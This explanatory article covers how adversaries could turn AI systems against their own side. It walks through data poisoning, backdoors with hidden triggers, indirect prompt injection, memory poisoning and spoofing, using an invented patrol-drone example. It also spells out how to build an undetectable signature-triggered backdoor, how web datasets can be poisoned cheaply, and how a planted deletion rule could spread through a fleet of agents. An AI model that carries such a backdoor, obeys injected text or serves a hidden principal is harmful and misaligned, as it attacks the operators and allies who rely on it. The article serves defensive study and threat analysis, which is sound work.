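# How Adversaries Could Turn AI Systems Against Their Own Side: Data Poisoning and Command Manipulation

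## The ways an AI system can be made to attack its own side

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now steer drones, identify targets in video, draft plans for military staffs and run commands on their owners' computers. A system's own side is the operator, owner, forces and allies it serves, along with their equipment and data. An adversary who gains some influence over the system's training, instructions or incoming signals may be able to turn it against that side while it otherwise works normally. For example, a drone might fire on a friendly convoy, or a software assistant might send its owner's files to a stranger.

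Attackers have two broad methods. Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Command manipulation is a looser term for false instructions, orders and signals that reach a system after training.

Most of the attacks described here make an AI system work against its purpose and towards the attacker's. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this an "integrity violation". Corrupting a drone's training data until its software misreads nearly everything is instead an "availability breakdown", which makes the drone useless but does not turn it on anyone.

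Honest errors fall outside this subject because no adversary causes them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the men on board. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, traced the loss of the Tornado to a wrong identification by the Patriot's software, a friend-or-foe signal with a known history of poor performance, and an operator who accepted the machine's answer. No one had tampered with the systems involved. The subject also excludes misalignment, in which ordinary training by a model's own developers gives it aims that nobody planted.

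These cases can look identical from the ground, since a missile has hit the wrong truck in each. The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. Accidental errors appear in tests about as often as in real use, provided the tests resemble that use, but an adversary can arrange for the harm never to appear in tests.

### How training and instructions steer a system

In this invented example, an army flies an armed patrol drone along a supply road. An onboard image classifier labels each vehicle in the camera picture as friendly, hostile or civilian. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, plans the mission. It uses the commander's orders, scouts' reports and the classifier's labels to write out where to fly and what to attack. A radio link carries orders to the drone and pictures back.

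The classifier is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out close to random. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the model's answer with the label a person supplied, and computes the loss, a number that is larger for worse answers. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η is a small step size. After many such steps, the classifier can tell friendly trucks from others quite well, although nobody has written down what a friendly truck looks like. The rule it uses is spread across the weights, and even its designers may be unable to read it.

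That opacity is half of what makes poisoning possible. The other half is that training lowers the average loss over the whole pile of data, whoever supplied it. If the attacker controls a share p of the pile, which researchers call the poison rate, the program in effect minimises

(1 − p) × L(clean) + p × L(poisoned).

Suppose the attacker adds photographs of friendly trucks with an odd mark to the training data and labels them "hostile". The mark almost never appears in the clean photographs, so learning from the attacker's photographs hardly interferes with learning from the clean ones. The classifier can learn to label friendly trucks correctly in general but call them "hostile" when the mark is present. It then has a backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition appears, and the mark is its trigger. The classifier still gets normal scores when tested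 on ordinary photographs.

Researchers need experiments to find how small the poisoned share of the data, p, can be, though Vassilev and colleagues judge that a fairly small share may be enough. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system did what the attacker wanted. Each study sets its own criteria for success, so the same results could be scored as 90% in one study and 60% in another.

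The planner's weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the open internet. Post-training then prepares it for use, using example answers written by people and people's preferences between its outputs. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model is directed through the text it receives. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Before each step, the harness combines the standing instructions, the commander's order, notes from earlier patrols and the latest reports, and sends them to the model. It then carries out whatever action the reply contains. A system that acts through tools in this way is called an agent.

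The pasting is itself a weakness. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and they compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets attackers slip commands into a database through a form meant for data. The planner receives both the commander's order and a scout's note about a roadside sign as text. Developers can train a model to give the order more weight, but nothing in the input enforces that priority.

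### What an attacker could change, and for how long

The table lists the points where an attacker could reach the patrol drone. Its last column gives the closest term in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues.

| What the attacker alters | Access needed | How long it lasts | NIST term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs or text | A way to add to or edit the data that developers collect | As long as the weights stay in use; further training may not remove it | Data poisoning |
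| The weights themselves | A place in the supply chain, or write access to the model file | Until the army replaces the model | Model poisoning |
| The planner's standing instructions | Write access to the harness | Until someone restores them | None (conventional cyber attack) |
| A report, document or image in the planner's input | Control of that one item | One mission, unless the planner saves it | Indirect prompt injection |
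| The planner's saved notes | Write access to the store, or an injection that the planner saves | Every later mission, until someone deletes the entry | Knowledge base poisoning |
| The scene before the camera | Control of an object's appearance | While the object is in view | Evasion |
| Radio orders or navigation signals | A transmitter, and a link that accepts false signals | While the signal lasts, though a missile does not come back | None (conventional cyber attack) |

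Access to training data is easier to get than it sounds. Many developers retrain their systems on data collected in service, so an enemy can add photographs to the training data by driving past the drone's camera. The army's own staff still label those photographs, so this enemy is limited to clean-label poisoning, which typically takes more poisoned examples than an attack that also controls the labels. An enemy can reach the planner's training data through the web. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of links rather than the content itself, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the internet domains on the list and replace their content. An army that starts from someone else's pretrained model also inherits whatever the supplier put in it. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both the buyer's own fine-tuning (further training for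 a particular use) and additional safety training.

To use a backdoor, an attacker usually needs access twice, once to the training data to plant it and once to the live input to set it off. For the patrol drone, somebody has to get the odd mark onto a friendly truck, behind friendly lines. An attacker can avoid this second step by choosing a trigger that will occur anyway, such as a place, a date or a marking that friendly trucks already carry. The attacker can also skip the trigger and poison a whole class of target, so that the classifier gets every friendly fuel tanker wrong. This is more reliable but harder to hide, because any test that includes fuel tankers will expose the fault.

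A secret loyalty is broader than a backdoor with a single trigger. It is planted behaviour that makes a model serve a hidden principal across many situations. For example, the drone's planner might bias its routes and reports in a foreign staff's favour whenever it had the chance. The idea makes sense only for a model with a wide range of behaviour, so it hardly applies to the classifier, which has only three labels.

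In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and crafts an input, such as a painted pattern, that the finished model misreads. NIST's category covers any such misreading, including a pattern that hides an enemy truck and so only keeps a drone from recognizing it. To turn the drone on its own side, the pattern has to make a friendly truck register as hostile, and the attacker can control the look of enemy trucks far more easily than that of friendly ones. An attacker who has the model's weights (a "white-box" attack) can compute a pattern directly, while one who lacks them (a "black-box" attack) has to query the model or practise on a substitute and hope the result carries over.

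Prompt injection means placing instructions in text or images that a model reads, so that it obeys the attacker. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues separate the direct form, in which the attacker is the system's own user, from the indirect form, in which a third party plants instructions in material the system will later take in. The drone's user is the army, so only the indirect form applies. An enemy might leave text on a sign for a scout to photograph, or in a captured document that staff load into the planner. The system then harms its own user, which Vassilev and colleagues regard as the common outcome of indirect injection. If the planner saves the planted text among its notes, the attack becomes memory poisoning, which means placing false records or instructions in a store that an agent consults in later sessions. The planted text then spoils every patrol instead of just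 one, until somebody reads through the notes.

Attacks on a system's radio link can work even if the system uses no machine learning. In spoofing, an adversary sends false signals that the system accepts as genuine, such as false satellite navigation signals. A forged order works the same way. Real drone hijackings are attacks of this kind. The NIST taxonomy leaves them out because it treats attacks on the platform around a model as conventional cybersecurity.

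The standard defence for the link is authentication, which checks that a message came from its stated sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Good authentication should stop a forged order from a stranger. It doesn't stop the photographed sign, because a real scout sends the image over a real radio with a valid signature. It also doesn't protect against a poisoned classifier, which may cause the system to fire on a friendly truck even when its orders are genuine.

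### Where the worry came from

Military writers raised this possibility well before language models could plan. Defense One (2015) reported a warning that a malfunction or cyber attack in autonomous weapons could cause "mass fratricide", the large-scale killing of friendly forces. According to the article, a software "kill switch" would help only while the communications link worked and the weapon still responded to commands.

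Scharre developed the argument the following February in the report on operational risk, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The argument is based on what Scharre calls damage potential, which is how much harm a weapon can do between starting to fail and the point when a person can correct it. That depends on the warhead, the number of shots, the speed of firing and the area the weapon can roam. A HARM anti-radar missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Harpy, a loitering munition that looks for radars by itself, can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have far more chances to find a friendly radar.

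One accident can become many because identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw or successful hack that affects one is likely to affect all of them. If an army's two hundred patrol drones use the same classifier, for example, a flaw in it is likely to affect the whole fleet. Soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time.

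Scharre described three ways an enemy could manipulate an AI system: hacking, spoofing and "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting the system's predictable habits. Behavioral hacking requires no access to the system. If a patrol drone always chases vehicles that leave the road, an enemy who has watched it for a week can lead it to a place where it will do damage.

Scharre argues by analogy. His cases are mostly accidents (Three Mile Island, the space shuttles, the Patriots), and he notes that autonomous weapons generally did not yet exist. The nearest thing to an attack is the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", over which US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulation, though its causes were in dispute. Scharre makes a good case that a failure could spread across a fleet before anyone stopped it, but he offers little on how easily an enemy could cause one.

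Scharre favoured having a person approve each engagement, but the Patriot cases make that remedy look less reliable too, because an operator approved the shot at the Tornado. People did halt the batteries after the two losses, which prevented many more.

Scharre wrote that a soldier who hears an order to attack friendly forces may well dismiss it as a clumsy enemy trick, while an autonomous system cannot consider the broader context. That was fair about weapons with fixed rules, but it is less true of the drone's planner, which can compare a set of target coordinates with the map and flag that they match its own base. However, an enemy can exploit the planner's use of context by supplying false context, such as a forged explanation for a forged order.

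The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure. The Department of Defense replaced that text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) on 25 January 2023. Debate over the rules has continued. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

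The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines an "unintended engagement" as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. It defines a "failure" as any loss of intended function, and the causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, cyber attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. Designers must build in safeguards proportionate to the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", and make AI components resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing. Unless an exemption or waiver applies, an autonomous weapon needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, and the reviewers must check that its testing accounts for enemy action.

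The directive's definition of failure puts sabotage and honest error in one category. That is reasonable for a safety rule, since the harm to a friendly convoy is the same either way, but a count of failures would not show how many an enemy had caused. The definition does not name data poisoning, and the closest entry is supply-chain infiltration. The directive also covers only weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. It would not apply to the patrol drone without its missiles, although the drone's false reports could still lead friendly artillery to fire on a friendly convoy. Nor does it cover planning aids that are not part of a weapon, or software agents used for desk work.

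## What theory shows about hiding and using a backdoor

The Pentagon's directive relies on testing to show that a weapon will not attack friendly forces. Tests measure ordinary faults well. Suppose the army tests the patrol drone's classifier on 10,000 pictures of friendly trucks, drawn at random from the kind the drone will see in service, and the classifier labels them all correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The army can therefore be 95% confident that the classifier mislabels no more than about 0.03% of such pictures.

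Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor triggered by one particular pattern of 64 bits, spread over the lowest brightness bits of 64 pixels. There are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If those bits are effectively random in ordinary pictures, the chance that any of the 10,000 tests contains the trigger is about 5 in 10¹⁶. A tester who knew which pixels to vary and checked a million patterns a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. The 0.03% bound still holds for ordinary pictures, but it doesn't apply when an attacker inserts the trigger on purpose, which causes a failure every time.

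That calculation covers only guessing the trigger. A tester who has the model file could also search the weights for signs of one, and cryptographers have studied whether an attacker can make that search fail too.

### A digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, such as a bank buying a model that approves or refuses loans. A dishonest company could sell applicants a service that guarantees approval by changing a few digits of their applications. The backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains the classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants.

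A preliminary version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The attacker divides the numbers that make up an input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. The altered network computes one bit from each group, based on whether the group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. If all n bits match the secret string, the network gives the attacker's answer instead of its usual one. A randomly chosen string matches any given input with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input match by flipping the signs of at most n numbers. However, anyone who can inspect the network's internals can read the secret string and use it.

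A digital signature removes that weakness. A signature scheme has a private key, which lets its owner sign messages, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one.

1. The attacker generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The attacker takes a working model h and treats every input as three parts: w, which is most of the input; y, a single bit that names the answer the attacker wants; and σ, a space of n bits.
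3. The attacker adds a circuit that uses the public key to check whether σ is a valid signature of w and y together.
4. If the signature is valid, the altered model outputs (−1)^y, which is +1 or −1 as the attacker chose. Otherwise it outputs h(w, y, σ), exactly as before.
5. To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y, signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

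An ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the model keeps its accuracy. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference. Reading the weights doesn't help find a trigger, because they reveal only the public key. Collecting triggers that the attacker has already used doesn't help either, since each signature is valid only for its own input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this last property non-replicability. In practice, a defender gains little by blocking the triggers seen so far.

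All of this depends on one assumption, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also depends on these one-way functions.

Further training by the army may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of about the same size, with one extra layer, that gives identical answers and that gradient descent cannot change. The new network has enough redundancy that slightly altering any single weight doesn't affect its output, so the term ∂L/∂w in the training rule is zero for every weight. The army would surely notice that training had no effect. But most natural versions of the signature checker resist further training even without this conversion, because ordinary data never activate them.

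The construction is much easier to use on a file that the attacker can edit directly, such as a satellite image on its way to a planning staff, than on a physical object. The signature covers the exact bits of w, and a camera pointed at a moving truck never records the same bits twice, so an attacker could hardly paint a valid signature on the truck. The paper notes that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some disturbance.

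### Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The signature checker hides its triggers, but an inspector might still recognise its circuit and know that the model has a backdoor. That would be enough for an army to reject the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one by sending it queries. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do so even with the full list of weights.

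They achieve white-box undetectability for a much narrower class of models. In the main example the classifier is a network with one hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the input x by the vector gᵢ, number by number, and adds up the results. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ at random from a bell curve, keeps it fixed, and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the same procedure on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers in the gᵢ. The altered vectors look like honest ones, but multiplying any of them by a secret key vector in the same way gives a result close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to any input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, which flips the classifier's answer.

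To detect this, an inspector would have to tell the doctored vectors from ordinary random ones. This is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues assume no efficient algorithm can solve, even on a quantum computer. They give a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, assuming it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

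| | Signature trigger | Doctored random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The finished model | The random numbers that training uses |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Hidden from queries | Yes | Yes |
| Presence hidden from a reader of the weights | No guarantee | Yes |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
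| Can an observer copy the trigger? | No | Yes, by subtracting an input from its altered version |

A company that doctors the random numbers used in training could still get a backdoor past a customer who supplies the data and demands a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training program. To prevent this, the customer would also have to control or verify the randomness. That remedy works only when the company is just lending computing power. If the customer is also buying expertise, there is no agreed program to check against.

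Later researchers have tried to build undetectable backdoors for the networks people actually use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this is hard because the 2022 proof compares the doctored weights with a known distribution of untampered random weights, and a pretrained model's weights follow no distribution that anyone can write down. Kalavasis and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Their result covers arbitrary neural networks and language models, but according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* the obfuscation remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) pursues the same goal for modern networks.

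*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also strengthens the guarantee, with backdoors that no algorithm can detect however much computing power it has, so the result doesn't depend on a computational problem remaining hard to solve. The 2022 construction was still not routine to build four years later. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) examines whether ordinary numerical libraries are enough to build it, and which parts are harder to implement than the theory suggests.

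A tester may also care less about proving that a backdoor exists than about triggering it in the laboratory. *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) aims for a backdoor that a tester cannot trigger even with access to the full weights. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the method compiles cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. This extends the most worrying property of the signature trigger to the kind of model that would plan the drone's missions, but it requires an attacker who can write the weights by hand.

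### When a defender can win

The army may only need to know whether the picture in front of the drone has just triggered a backdoor, rather than whether the classifier has one somewhere. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem as a game.

The attacker starts by choosing an ordinary function f and a distribution of inputs. One input, x*, is then picked at random to be the trigger. The attacker has to produce an altered function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but agrees with f on all but a small share ε of inputs. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger. The defender also gets the full description of the function and must say which case it is. The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions could be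 mirror images of each other, and nobody could tell which was the original.

A defender with unlimited computing power can use the suspect model's other answers to check its answer to a suspicious input. The defender takes a modest random sample of the model's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and raises the alarm if the majority prediction differs from the model's answer. Most samples contain none of the attacker's changes because the attacker changed so few answers.

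How well this defense works depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender succeeds with probability at least roughly 1 − 15dε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the bound is 98.5%. If d is a million, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. A rarer trigger helps this defender, although it defeats ordinary testing. But the defender needs many more samples than d to learn anything, and for a large neural network that amounts to training the model again.

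For defenders with realistic computing power, the results are mixed. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Sometimes defence takes far less computation than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of an unusually long series. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needed too many.

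They also prove that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist. In the proof, the attacker starts with a function whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. The attacker makes a version of the key that works everywhere except at the input x*, inserts the wrong answer for x*, and obfuscates the program. The defender can't detect the change without knowing the correct answer at x*, which the program no longer reveals. The theorem rules out a universal efficient defence, but it leaves open whether trained networks can be defended, because something like a truck classifier doesn't behave like a sequence of coin tosses.

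Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take another approach, removing backdoors without looking for them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The random u hides the original sum, so a fault on that sum no longer matters. Each run makes three calls, so it goes wrong at most 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many runs is almost always right.

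Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to a model that predicts a quantity close to a linear function of its inputs. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at a chosen input x*. The defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line with x*, uses the results to calculate what the answer at x* should be, repeats this, and takes the median. The random points are typically far from x*, in regions where the attacker cannot have corrupted much without ruining the model's accuracy. The method loses some precision, and in the basic version the error can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

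The other main method produces a whole clean model. It applies when the true labels are close to a function built from a few strong components, such as a shallow decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few inputs. The defender queries the suspect model, using an old algorithm by Goldreich and Levin, to find which components matter, then measures their sizes again from fresh, trustworthy data. The rebuilt model comes out the same whatever the attacker did to the original.

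These guarantees require only that the suspect model have good average accuracy, which a defender can check easily, but they make strong assumptions about the task. Nobody expects the difference between a friendly truck and a hostile one to be a linear function of pixel brightness, or to depend on a handful of pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that the techniques could one day work on real models.

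Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also analysed a more familiar remedy, which is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers. It requires some smoothness in the task, but not such a simple structure. It works only if the defender adds enough noise to disrupt the attacker's alteration. An attacker who knows the noise level can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near the chosen one, so that the average is wrong too.

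### What changes when the attacker can only poison data

The cryptographic backdoors above all assume an attacker with deep access, who tampers with the randomness used in training, writes the weights or chooses the function. A dishonest contractor or someone who has broken into the model file could have that access, but someone who slips a few documents or photographs into a training set would not. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought that existing statistical defences made poisoning an unlikely way to create an undetectable backdoor.

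Kaneko proved a sharper limit in October 2026 for attackers whose only influence is through the labels on poisoned examples. They cannot plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but infeasible for a defender to work out. A training run that installs the rule from labelled examples is itself a program that learns the rule, so poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient program can learn. A defender who has the weights and as many examples as the attacker used can run the same program and recover the rule.

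Kaneko tested this on four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of sixteen numbers as inputs. The trigger was either a large value at a single secret position or a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers, a kind of rule cryptographers use because it is hard to learn. With 10,000 triggering examples of the single-position rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender who trained on equivalent examples reached 85% to 93%. With the weighted sum, both stayed at about 50%, the level of chance. The attacker's models reached 82% to 87% on their training examples, so they memorised those examples without learning the rule.

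The defender needs a representative set of labelled inputs that trigger the backdoor, but ordinary testing is very unlikely to produce even one, as the 64-bit calculation shows. Kaneko suggests getting these examples from deliberate attack exercises or from investigations after an incident. For the patrol drone, such an incident could be the destruction of a friendly truck. Existing tools that search a model for its trigger can also help. In one experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. Labels obtained with such a tool were good enough for sets of up to eight strings but mostly failed at ten.

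The theorem also leaves out attackers who use a secret to design the poisoned inputs. It doesn't obviously cover clean-label poisoning, such as driving past the drone's camera. It concerns only how hard a backdoor is to reconstruct, not how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, which has to be determined by experiment.

### The "Order 66" analysis

Even a perfectly hidden backdoor does no harm in a system that can't act. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines what else has to go wrong before a hidden rule can turn a fleet of software agents against its owners. The paper, from Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, takes its nickname from *Star Wars*, in which clone soldiers with hidden implants kill their own commanders when they receive an order called Order 66.

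Matsuoka argues that disaster requires six conditions to hold at the same time. In the main example, a company runs the same agent on its programmers' laptops, build servers and cloud accounts. For each condition, the table gives the matching detail from the example and a measure that would prevent the condition.

| Condition | In the company | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | A popular add-on or shared memory record contains a rule to delete everything | Checking the origin of every model, add-on and record |
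| Dormancy | The rule survives for months without showing itself | Rebuilding memory and settings from trusted records |
| Trigger | A routine-looking email contains the right combination of topics | Keeping untrusted text away from the agents |
| Authority | The agent holds credentials that allow deletion | A gate outside the model that refuses bulk deletion |
| Reachable target | Code and stored files lie within reach of those credentials | Read-only storage |
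| Failed recovery | The same credentials can damage the backups | Backups kept offline |

Poisoning an AI system's memory has the same effect as implanting a backdoor in its weights, and replacing the model would leave the planted rule in place. The person who triggers the rule need not know the person who planted it, because they could discover the trigger on their own.

Besides these six conditions, the attack has to reach many agents, and Matsuoka sets out three routes. In pre-positioning, a tampered model or add-on carries the rule to every customer and a later broadcast triggers it. In later seeding, the agents start out clean and pick up the rule from shared memory or documents, and again a broadcast triggers it. In peer spread, infected agents pass the rule or its trigger to other agents, as a computer worm does. In logical form, the fleet suffers the disaster if

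all six conditions hold AND ( (tampered release AND broadcast) OR (later seeding AND broadcast) OR peer spread ).

The sets of defences follow from this expression. Breaking any one of the six conditions is enough. A defender who can't be sure of doing that can block the routes instead, and there are two minimal ways to do so: stopping trigger broadcasts and peer spread, or stopping tampered releases, later seeding and peer spread. Dropping any item from either set leaves a route open. A company that only scanned new models for backdoors would still be exposed to later seeding and peer spread.

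The logic is sound, but it depends on the list of routes being complete. A backdoor that waits for a date needs no broadcast, since every computer has a clock. Blocking broadcasts would therefore fail against it, and the defender would have to use the longer set or one of the six conditions instead.

Matsuoka favours the conditions that ordinary software can enforce. Proving that no implant exists means searching weights, memory and add-ons for a hidden meaning, whereas a gate outside the model only has to permit or block a particular action. This is good advice for office systems but harder to apply to an armed drone, because firing is the drone's purpose and a destroyed convoy cannot be restored from a backup. Matsuoka notes that even in office systems recovery cannot undo the first deletion and only stops the damage from becoming lasting or fleet-wide. An army could still build a gate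 that blocks any shot close to a known friendly position, but it would work only if an enemy had not spoofed those positions.

Matsuoka also works through an example of peer spread with two classes of agent. Networked agents can write to shared memory and send messages, while more isolated agents only consume some of what the networked ones produce. Each number below is the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes before somebody removes it. Matsuoka invented these numbers for the example.

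| One infected agent of this class | Infects networked agents | Infects isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked, no controls | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated, no controls | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Networked, with controls | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Isolated, with controls | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Without controls, an outbreak grows by about 9% with each generation of infections and doubles roughly every eight generations, because infections pass between the two classes. It would die out if confined to either class, since a networked agent infects only 0.75 other networked agents and an isolated agent only 0.45 other isolated ones. The growth factor for the whole system is the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two grid of numbers, which is (1.20 + √0.97)/2 = 1.092. With controls, the factor is (0.47 + √0.0849)/2 = 0.381, and the outbreak shrinks by more than 60% each generation.

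Infections between classes can make an outbreak grow even when a and d, the infection numbers within each class, are both below 1. This happens when b × c exceeds (1 − a) × (1 − d), where b and c are the infection numbers between classes. Without controls, b × c is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22, which exceeds the threshold of 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. If an isolated agent infected 0.34 networked ones instead of 0.55, the product would be 0.136 and the outbreak would die out. The result is that sensitive to numbers nobody has measured, but the test is still useful because it accounts for the loop between the classes, which an average over the fleet would hide.

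The calculation applies only early in an outbreak, while uninfected agents are plentiful and infected ones act independently. It also leaves out pre-positioning, such as an implant that arrives in a common update and reaches every machine at once, whatever the growth factor. The fleet of identical patrol drones is closer to that case.

Matsuoka supports each step of the chain with published experiments on agents and with recorded incidents, then sets a rule for combining them. Evidence for every step shows that each is feasible, but not that the whole chain has happened or that the steps would work as well together as they did separately. For example, if researchers planted a rule in one company's model with 90% success, and a different experiment spread a message among another company's agents with 60% success, the results could not be multiplied to give a 54% chance of an attack, because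 the second experiment did not involve the implant from the first. Similarly, several real incidents that each cover part of the chain do not amount to one that covers all of it.

By that standard, the review found no public record of the complete attack up to 5 August 2026, and no forensic confirmation that anyone had planted a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. Matsuoka limits both findings to the public sources reviewed. The theorems on hiding give another reason for caution about the second finding, because an inspector could examine a model with a well-hidden backdoor and find nothing.

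## Experiments that poison the training data of language models

Kaneko's theorem does not establish how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, or whether an outsider could get that many into a training set. To find out, researchers have poisoned training data, trained language models on it and counted how often the models misbehaved.

### How an outsider gets into the training data

The standard account is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, published by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2023. They estimated that in 2022 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two well-known image datasets by spending about $60 on lapsed domains that the dataset linked to. Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, because dataset builders copy it from periodic snapshots. An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due can edit a page just beforehand, and the snapshot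 will keep the edit even if volunteers soon undo it. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers and recommended simple fixes, such as publishing a checksum for each image so that a new owner of the domain couldn't swap the image unnoticed.

Checksums don't help much with language models, because developers train them largely on text that crawlers copy from the open web. An attacker can post documents and wait for a crawler to copy them. The remaining obstacle is the filtering that developers do afterwards, which may be weak. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 work by Victoria Graf and colleagues, who found that planted content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines. It also cites Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues, who found that a backdoor's trigger need not appear explicitly in the poisoned text, which gives filters less to detect.

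Many developers now send AI agents to do tasks on websites and train later models on records of what the agents did. This gives attackers a new way to poison training data, because someone who controls a web page the agents visit can influence those records without editing the dataset directly.

### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe attackers' effort as the percentage of the training data they had to poison. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger training sets would protect larger models, since one person can't write 0.1% of the internet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights), and their training sets had 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the words and word fragments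 that a language model reads.

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size. Together the documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, which is 0.007% of the smallest training set and 0.00016% of the largest. The attack worked about as well with the largest training set, even though the poisoned share was more than 40 times smaller. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

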